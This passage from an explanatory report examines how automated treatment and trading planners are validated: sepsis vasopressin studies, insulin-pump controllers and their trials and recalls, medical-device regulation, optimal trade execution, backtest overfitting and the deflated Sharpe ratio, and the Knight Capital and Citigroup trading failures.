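Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that, to explain the whole result, such a hidden factor would need to raise both the likelihood of following the rule and the risk of death by about 46 percent. Applying the same formula to the upper end of the interval, 0.91, gives about 27 percent, so a weaker factor could make the benefit statistically uncertain. They also ran two checks for associations that should not exist and found none. But the link with survival was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps, weighted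 the parts of the reward equally or lowered the discount factor to 0.95.

Earlier trials suggest a smaller benefit. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, cites a pooled estimate in which vasopressin and similar drugs lowered the risk of death by 5 percent, with an interval from a 13 percent reduction to a 4 percent increase. It calls the OVISS benefit larger than expected. Those trials did not test the OVISS rule, so good timing could still explain part of the difference. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, Natalie Achamallah, a critical care director, says that OVISS "does not tell us that reinforcement learning is better" than clinicians at these decisions.

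### Trials and experiments since then

One randomised trial, VASSPR, directly tests when to start vasopressin. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial. Each month, 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho switch between starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 µg/kg/min and waiting until it reaches 0.4 µg/kg/min. The rule each hospital used first was randomised, so unrecorded differences between patients should balance out. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, a copy of the registry entry, lists July 2026 as the end of data collection for the main outcome. No results appear to be public yet.

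VASSPR may not settle the matter, because it could easily miss a benefit as large as the one OVISS reported. Its protocol assumes that about 70 percent of participants will reach the lower threshold and that 40 percent of those will die. The odds ratio of 0.81 from OVISS would reduce that death rate to 35 percent, a difference of about 3.5 percentage points across the whole trial. The planned 2,050 participants give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 5.4 points. VASSPR also compares two fixed thresholds, whereas OVISS recommends a different time for each patient.

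A planner's value in practice depends on what doctors do with its advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first evaluated a sepsis program on the records of 6,928 patients. It scored significantly higher than the doctors overall. Its estimated value was slightly lower than the doctors' among patients with many abnormal signs and among those whose reasonable treatments varied widely. That difference could be due to chance, but the drop in performance compared with other patients was statistically significant.

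They then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six written cases, all complex. Five experts had decided beforehand which treatments were optimal.

| Advice shown | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
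| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No kind of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice. Physicians given a single recommendation did much better than the program, often because they changed a poor recommendation slightly and chose a better treatment. They also chose the exact recommended treatment 18.8 percentage points more often than unaided physicians did, and were about as likely to follow a poor recommendation as a good one. The experiment involved no real patients, and "optimal" treatments were those the experts considered best. Still, it shows how a program can outperform doctors on recorded cases and do badly in the cases where doctors most want help.

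Researchers have tested reinforcement learning in randomised health care trials. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a large one, but it concerns physical activity, where a poor suggestion does far less harm than a wrong dose.

### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin damages the body over years and can cause a dangerous build-up of acids within hours, while too much can cause unconsciousness or death. An automated system reads glucose from a sensor under the skin every five minutes and adjusts an insulin pump.

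Insulin dosing is much easier to plan than sepsis treatment. The main outcome is visible within hours, the sensor measures it directly, and decades of experiments have produced good models of how glucose responds to insulin. But meals and exercise remain hard to predict, and the pump can't take back insulin it has delivered.

Some systems use model predictive control, a form of planning that needs no tree search. A simplified version chooses the next N doses, u_1 to u_N, to minimise

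$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[(\hat g_k-g^{*})^2+\lambda\,(u_k-u_{\text{base}})^2\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le u_k\le u_{\max}.$$

Here ĝ_k is the predicted glucose, g* the target, u_base the patient's usual dose and λ a penalty on departing from it. The pump gives only the first dose, and the program plans again five minutes later.

The prediction has to count insulin that is still working. In an invented example, a patient's glucose is 200 mg/dL, the target is 110, each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40, and two earlier units have yet to act. Those two units will bring glucose down to 120, so another quarter of a unit is enough. A program that ignored them would give 2.25 units and send glucose towards 30, which is life-threatening.

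Control-IQ, made by Tandem Diabetes Care, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and adjusts insulin by fixed rules. It reduces insulin delivery if the prediction is below 112.5 mg/dL and stops it below 70. It increases delivery if the prediction is above 160, and above 180 it can give an extra dose of up to 60 percent of the calculated amount, at most once an hour. If the sensor signal is lost, the pump returns to preset rates.

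Developers could test such rules in a simulator first. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator with 300 virtual patients, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, as a substitute for animal tests of insulin controllers. Control-IQ also came from work at Virginia, so the simulator and the controller could have shared a mistaken assumption, and trials in people were still necessary.

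The pivotal trial (Brown et al., *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2019) randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 or over to Control-IQ or to a pump and sensor without automated control. Over six months, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61 to 71 percent with Control-IQ and stayed at 59 percent without it. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points (95 percent interval, 9 to 14), or about 2.6 hours a day. Time with low glucose (below 70 mg/dL) also fell slightly.

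Nobody in either group had severe low glucose, but the trial was too small to rule it out. The 112 people using Control-IQ contributed about 56 years of use, so the zero-failure rule excludes only rates above about 5 episodes per 100 person-years. One Control-IQ user developed ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid caused by a lack of insulin.

Later failures have come from parts around the controller. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that repeatedly crashed and restarted, which drained the pump's battery until insulin delivery stopped. The FDA reported 224 injuries and no deaths. In November 2025 Abbott warned that about 3 million FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors might read too low. It had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths possibly linked to the fault. Some automated pumps use the Plus sensor, and a falsely low reading makes them hold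 back insulin the patient needs. The injury and death counts are not failure rates, because many events go unreported and a report does not prove the cause.

Reinforcement learning has also been tested for insulin dosing, on a small scale. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, describes a program that learned doses by interacting with a model of patients built from hospital records. In a trial of 16 hospital patients, average daily glucose fell from about 200 to 155 mg/dL. The trial had no comparison group, and hospital patients often improve anyway as staff control their meals and adjust their doses. Even if none of the 16 patients suffered serious harm, the zero-failure rule would exclude only a serious-harm rate above 17 percent.

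Some of the same researchers took part in a larger randomised trial of an AI dosing system, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025. Among 149 hospital patients, those dosed by the system spent about 76 percent of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 74 percent for those dosed by doctors as usual. This supports the claim that the system controls glucose no worse than doctors do, but not that it does so better.

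### From old records to routine care

The first stage of validation is retrospective. Developers freeze the policy, evaluate it on records from later patients and other hospitals, and report how many records actually support the estimate. They should also have clinicians review the situations where the policy departs most from normal practice. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, note that the lack of a standard procedure has often led to overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations.

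The system then runs silently, working on live data while nobody sees its advice. This exposes late laboratory results, missing measurements and mismatched units, which cleaned historical data can hide. It can't show whether the system helps patients, because the advice doesn't affect their care.

The next step is a supervised pilot, in which a clinician approves each dose and the system can recommend only treatments within fixed limits. The developers learn how often clinicians override the system and why. If 300 patients are treated without serious harm from its advice, the rate of such harm is probably below 1 in 100, which is far from proof of safety.

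Only a randomised trial can show that patients do better because of the system. A sepsis trial needs about 7,500 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33 to 30 percent. A doctor who learns from the system's advice may also use it on patients in the comparison group, so it can be better to randomise whole hospitals or wards than individual patients, but this usually requires even more patients.

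Hospitals need to keep monitoring a planner after approval because it can change the data it relies on. Once doctors follow its advice, they stop trying alternatives, so later records include fewer similar patients who received different treatments. Continuing to randomise some decisions between acceptable treatments would preserve that information.

### What regulators require

In the United States, the requirements depend on risk and on who makes the decision. A program that controls an insulin pump is a medical device and needs FDA authorisation. Controllers like Control-IQ are in the middle of three risk classes and must meet special requirements for clinical data, reliable communication with sensors and pumps, and fault handling. A company generally needs permission from the FDA and an ethics board before it studies a high-risk device in patients.

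Software that just advises clinicians can fall outside device regulation, but only if the clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. A sepsis planner would have trouble meeting that condition if its advice came from a network trained on thousands of records and a doctor had only minutes to decide.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation puts closed-loop systems that treat patients in its highest risk class, a stricter classification than the American one. Advisory software is also in that class if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Before the product goes on sale, an independent organisation called a notified body examines the manufacturer's quality system and clinical evidence. The EU's AI Act will add duties on data, record-keeping and human oversight for many of these devices, but those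 duties do not apply yet.

Both systems require manufacturers to report serious incidents, and both restrict updates. Normally a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new review. Under a law passed in December 2022, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan lists the intended changes and the tests each new version must pass, and it assesses the risks. For example, a company could get permission in advance to retrain a glucose predictor on new data, provided its errors at low glucose did not increase on a fixed test set. A change outside the plan, such as extending the device to young children, would need a separate submission.

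The AI Act has a similar provision for changes that the manufacturer described and had assessed at the start. Under either law, the value of such a plan depends on its tests. If the only test is off-policy evaluation on old records, an updated sepsis planner could pass despite having the same hidden confounding as the version it replaces.

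## What must a trading planner show before it trades, and how has it done?

A fund that wants to sell a large holding has to decide how fast to sell, a problem traders call execution. Selling quickly pushes the price down, while selling slowly leaves the fund exposed to market moves for longer. Under simple assumptions, the problem has an exact solution that needs no search. Researchers have since trained programs that adapt to the market as they trade, but they have tested nearly all of them only in simulators. The best-documented disaster, Knight Capital's loss of over $460 million in 2012, had little to do with planning. It happened after a technician missed one server during a software update.

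### Selling a million shares

*Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999) divides the time available for selling into periods of length τ. The trader sells n_k shares in period k and holds x_k shares at the end of it. The cost of a schedule, called implementation shortfall, is the value of the initial holding at the starting price minus the money the trader receives from selling it.

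Selling affects the price in two ways. Temporary impact lowers the price only for the shares sold in that period, and permanent impact lowers it for the rest of the sale. If both are proportional to the rate of selling, the expected cost E and its variance V are

$$E=\tfrac12\theta X^2+\varepsilon X+\frac{1}{\tau}\left(\eta-\tfrac12\theta\tau\right)\sum_k n_k^2,\qquad V=\sigma^2\tau\sum_k x_k^2.$$

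X is the initial holding, θ measures permanent impact, η measures temporary impact and σ is the volatility of the price. The fixed cost per share, ε, includes half the gap between buying and selling prices. The trader minimises E + λV, where λ expresses dislike of risk, and the best schedule is

$$x_k=\frac{\sinh\big(\kappa(T-t_k)\big)}{\sinh(\kappa T)}\,X,\qquad \kappa\approx\sqrt{\lambda\sigma^2/\eta}.$$

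T is the deadline, t_k is the time at the end of period k, and sinh is the hyperbolic sine. A larger κ means faster selling at the start.

In Almgren and Chriss's example, a trader has five days to sell a million shares priced at $50, in a stock that trades about 5 million shares a day. Their formulas give these results:

| Schedule | Sold on day 1 | Expected cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
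| Everything at once | 1,000,000 | $2.56 million | 0 |
| Optimal for λ = 10⁻⁶ | 458,000 | $0.91 million | $0.60 million |
| Equal amounts each day | 200,000 | $0.66 million | $1.04 million |

The optimal schedule costs about $250,000 more on average than equal daily sales and reduces the standard deviation by 42 percent. No other schedule has a lower expected cost for the same variance. (The zero in the first row arises because the model lets the trader sell the whole first batch before the price moves.)

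### What the result assumes

A trader who recalculates the schedule after two days gets the rest of the original schedule, because price changes in the model are independent and past changes don't help predict later ones. A tree search could only approximate the formula's exact answer, with sampling error.

The formula also assumes that volatility is known and constant, that impact is linear, and that temporary impact disappears by the next period. Almgren and Chriss expect linearity to be most doubtful for temporary impact. They extend the model to scheduled news, such as an earnings report. The trader follows one schedule until the announcement and then switches to another that depends on the outcome, but unexpected news can make any schedule out of date.

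An error in the model can affect the forecast much more than the decision. If temporary impact is really twice the assumed figure, the schedule optimized for the assumed figure costs $1.67 million on average instead of the forecast $0.91 million. But optimizing for the true figure would lower E + λV by only about $95,000, or 5 percent.

Almgren and Chriss also estimated how much a trader could gain by exploiting correlations between successive price changes. Their estimates range from $19 to about $2,600 a day, regardless of the size of the holding. Such gains are negligible for a large sale, so adaptive planners need another source of advantage.

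### Programs that adapt

One possible source is the order book, the list of offers to buy and sell at each price. Espana, Hafsi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models*, trained a program in a simulated order book that reacts to its trades. Every 25 seconds, the program buys none, half or all of the shares on offer at the best price. Price impact in this simulator is nonlinear. Buying all those shares raises the price, which then tends to fall back, while buying half tends to start a slow rise.

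After about 500,000 practice orders, the program completed 20,000 test orders at an average cost of 0.259, compared with 0.365 for buying at an even pace and 0.342 for the best fixed rule. Its costs varied more than those of the best fixed rule, with a standard deviation of 0.631 against 0.472. Training and testing used the same simulator, fitted to 2010–2012 data for one French stock, so the result does not show how the program would do in a real market. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025) also reports beating standard strategies, again only in simulated markets.

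Tree search is rarer in this field. *A Monte Carlo method for optimal portfolio executions* (2013) comes close, because it repeatedly recalculates the selling rate from simulations in which a simpler rule makes the later trades. In *Deep Hedging Under Non-Convexity* (2025), Maggiolo, Nuti and colleagues applied an AlphaZero-style search to hedging, which means trading simple assets to offset the risk of a complex contract. In simulated markets, the search consistently found near-optimal strategies where a widely used neural-network method settled on worse ones. But they assumed that the investor's trades do not move prices, which removes the main difficulty of execution. They also point out that UCT loses its guarantee when neural networks are added to it.

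No tree-search planner appears to have a published record of executing live orders. A program trained by reinforcement learning does have one, in *Practical Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Trade Execution* (2023), a paper by employees of Qraft Technologies, the Korean company that sells it. They compare its prices with the market's volume-weighted average price (VWAP) over the same hours:

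| Period | Orders | Average advantage over VWAP | Orders that beat VWAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2020 | 503 | 11.0 basis points | 54.3% |
| 2021 | 3,829 | 2.0 basis points | 51.3% |
| Both | 4,332 | 3.0 basis points | 51.6% |

A basis point is a hundredth of a percent, so the overall advantage is worth about $300 on a $1 million order. The paper gives no error bars. If the orders were independent, a 51.6 percent success rate would be about 2.1 standard errors above one half, but the 2021 rate would be only 1.5 standard errors above. Orders placed on the same day are probably not independent, which weakens the evidence.

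VWAP is also an easy benchmark for a large order to match, because the order's own trades enter the average. A seller responsible for nearly all of a day's trading would match VWAP almost exactly, even if the price collapsed. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review of AI in investing, recommends measuring shortfall from a price fixed in advance and comparing the program with an execution schedule given the same order and information.

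### Why a backtest flatters

A backtest runs a strategy on historical market data and adds up what it would have earned, but the recorded prices do not react to the strategy's trades. If Almgren and Chriss's trader compared schedules on recorded prices and added only the fixed cost per share, selling everything at once would appear to cost $62,500 and carry no risk. Under their model, it would cost $2.56 million. An optimiser that relied on this backtest would therefore choose the most expensive schedule in the table.

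Markets also change, so a pattern that a strategy exploits may disappear when other traders discover it or an exchange alters its fees. Qraft's smaller advantage in 2021 could reflect such a change, or chance in the first 503 orders.

The third problem is that developers try many strategies and keep the best. They often rank them by the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above that of a safe investment by the standard deviation of returns. With daily data and 250 trading days a year, the annual figure is

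$$\mathrm{SR}=\sqrt{250}\;\frac{\bar r-r_f}{s},$$

where r̄ is the average daily return, r_f the safe return and s the standard deviation. A strategy that earns 10 percent a year above the safe return, with a standard deviation of 20 percent, has a ratio of 0.5.

Now take a strategy with no skill, whose true ratio is zero. Over 250 independent days, its average return has a standard deviation of s/√250. Dividing by s and multiplying by √250 gives a measured annual ratio with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. If developers test 100 such strategies independently, the chance that all of them score below z is Φ(z)¹⁰⁰, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The highest score therefore averages

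$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\; d\big[\Phi(z)^{100}\big]\approx 2.5.$$

This is the optimizer's curse applied to strategies. A fund that sustained a ratio of 2.5 for years would be exceptional, but that is the expected best result from testing 100 worthless strategies on one year of data. Using five years of data would lower the expected best ratio to about 1.1, and testing 1,000 strategies on one year would raise it to about 3.2.

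### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado proposed a correction in 2014. It first estimates the score that the best of N strategies without skill would reach:

$$\mathrm{SR}_0=\sqrt{v}\left[(1-c)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac1N\right)+c\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac1{Ne}\right)\right]$$

Here v is the variance of the measured ratios across all the strategies tried, and c is about 0.577. For 100 strategies and one year, this gives an annual figure of 2.53, close to the exact average. The deflated Sharpe ratio then compares the winner with that figure:

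$$\mathrm{DSR}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\widehat{\mathrm{SR}}-\mathrm{SR}_0)\sqrt{n-1}}{\sqrt{1-g_3\widehat{\mathrm{SR}}+\frac{g_4-1}{4}\widehat{\mathrm{SR}}^2}}\right)$$

The ratios in this formula are daily, and n is the number of days. The skewness g₃ measures how lopsided the returns are, and the kurtosis g₄ measures how often extreme returns occur. The result is the approximate chance that a strategy with a true ratio of SR₀ would have scored lower than the winner did.

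With normally distributed returns, a winning strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 has a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.49, so it has done no better than luck would predict. If it had been the only strategy tested, the same formula with SR₀ set to zero would give 0.99. A winning strategy with an annual ratio of 3.5 has a deflated ratio of 0.83, and it would need an annual ratio of about 4.2 to reach 0.95.

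The correction depends on an accurate count of trials. Developers rarely record every variation they discard, and a hundred versions of one idea count as far fewer than a hundred independent strategies. The correction also doesn't account for changes in the market or for the effect the planner's own trades would have had on prices.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened at the firm on 1 August 2012. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

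Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers moved the function that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and nobody retested Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the software to one of eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

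When the market opened on 1 August, the flag made the eighth server run Power Peg, which kept sending orders after customers' orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, and lost more than $460 million.

Staff had several chances to prevent or limit the damage. Before the market opened, 97 automated emails reported the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not set them up as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which then began running Power Peg too.

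The account where the trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped orders when the account exceeded it. Knight's combined positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at that limit could have acted within about a second.

The failures at Knight were in deployment and controls. They aren't evidence for or against any planning theorem, because even an optimal schedule would have gone through the same router.

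### A basket worth $444 billion

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered 58 million as the quantity, which created a basket worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an algorithm that spreads sales over the day, which sold $1.4 billion of shares in European markets before the trader cancelled the order.

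In May 2024 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority fined Citigroup's London trading business a total of £61.6 million. The FCA found that no control rejected the whole basket of shares, and that the trader could dismiss a pop-up without reading all its warnings. The algorithm had been given the wrong objective, selling $189 billion of shares, so a better selling schedule would not have helped.

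### Controls before and during trading

Two sets of rules cover many of the necessary controls. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, applies to American brokers with direct access to markets. The European Union's RTS 6, in force since 2018, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and Britain kept a version after leaving the EU. Both are meant to protect markets and firms from runaway orders, and neither requires a firm to show that its strategy is profitable.

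Developers themselves therefore have to guard against overfitting. They should set aside data for a final test and use it once. If a strategy with no skill scored 2.5 because it was the luckiest of a hundred, its score on new data will average zero. If developers check the reserved data after every change, that data becomes part of the search for a strategy.

The next step is to replay recorded markets with simulated impact added. Qraft replayed its live orders in its own simulator and found a strong positive correlation between simulated and real results. It trained the program on orders of at most 1 percent of a day's volume, so this result is weak evidence about orders large enough to move the price substantially. As with simulated traffic, the replay's accuracy is limited by its model of how others react.

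Conformance tests then check that the system communicates correctly with each exchange, including when the exchange rejects an order or the connection drops. RTS 6 requires these tests, a test environment separate from live trading, and stress tests at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

Live trading should start small. RTS 6 requires firms to set limits in advance on the number of instruments, the size of orders and positions, and the number of venues. A gradual start helps only if it runs the new code. Knight installed its software on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but the exchange programme it was written for did not begin until 1 August, so the fault could not appear before then.

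Pre-trade limits block an order before it reaches the market. Rule 15c3-5 requires limits on each customer's and the broker's total exposure, and checks for duplicate orders and orders with unreasonable prices or sizes. RTS 6 requires similar limits on price, value, volume and the number of messages. These checks belong at the last point before the exchange. Knight had controls earlier in the process, but it did not compare the orders leaving its router with those entering it.

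Limits can also prevent a planner from completing an order. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* warns that a program with lower average costs may be unacceptable if it occasionally fails to complete an order meant to reduce risk. Espana and colleagues' program left 0.045 percent of its test orders incomplete.

A kill switch cancels all outstanding orders at once, and RTS 6 requires firms to have one. Rule 15c3-5 doesn't use the term, but the SEC faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Stopping leaves the firm with whatever it holds at that moment. In Almgren and Chriss's example, a trader who stops after the first day of the optimal schedule still has 542,000 shares, whose value changes by about $515,000 on a typical day. Someone has to decide in advance who will sell the remaining shares and how.

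Both sets of rules require an annual review. Under Rule 15c3-5, the chief executive must certify that the controls comply. In March 2012, five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Knight had also drawn narrow lessons from earlier mistakes in its reviews. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million after one desk traded on leftover test data, and it fixed that desk's system without asking whether others could send erroneous orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case over the 2012 failure, the SEC's first under the rule (SEC, 2013).

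In August 2025 the FCA published a review of algorithmic trading controls at firms that trade with their own money. The regulator found examples of good practice, but also weaknesses in some firms' testing, documentation and surveillance.

Firms publish very little about how reliably their systems trade. Qraft's paper reports average prices and success rates but not how often the program malfunctioned or a limit stopped it. Regulators describe the failures they punish, but not how many orders similar systems handled without trouble, so no one can calculate a failure rate from their cases.
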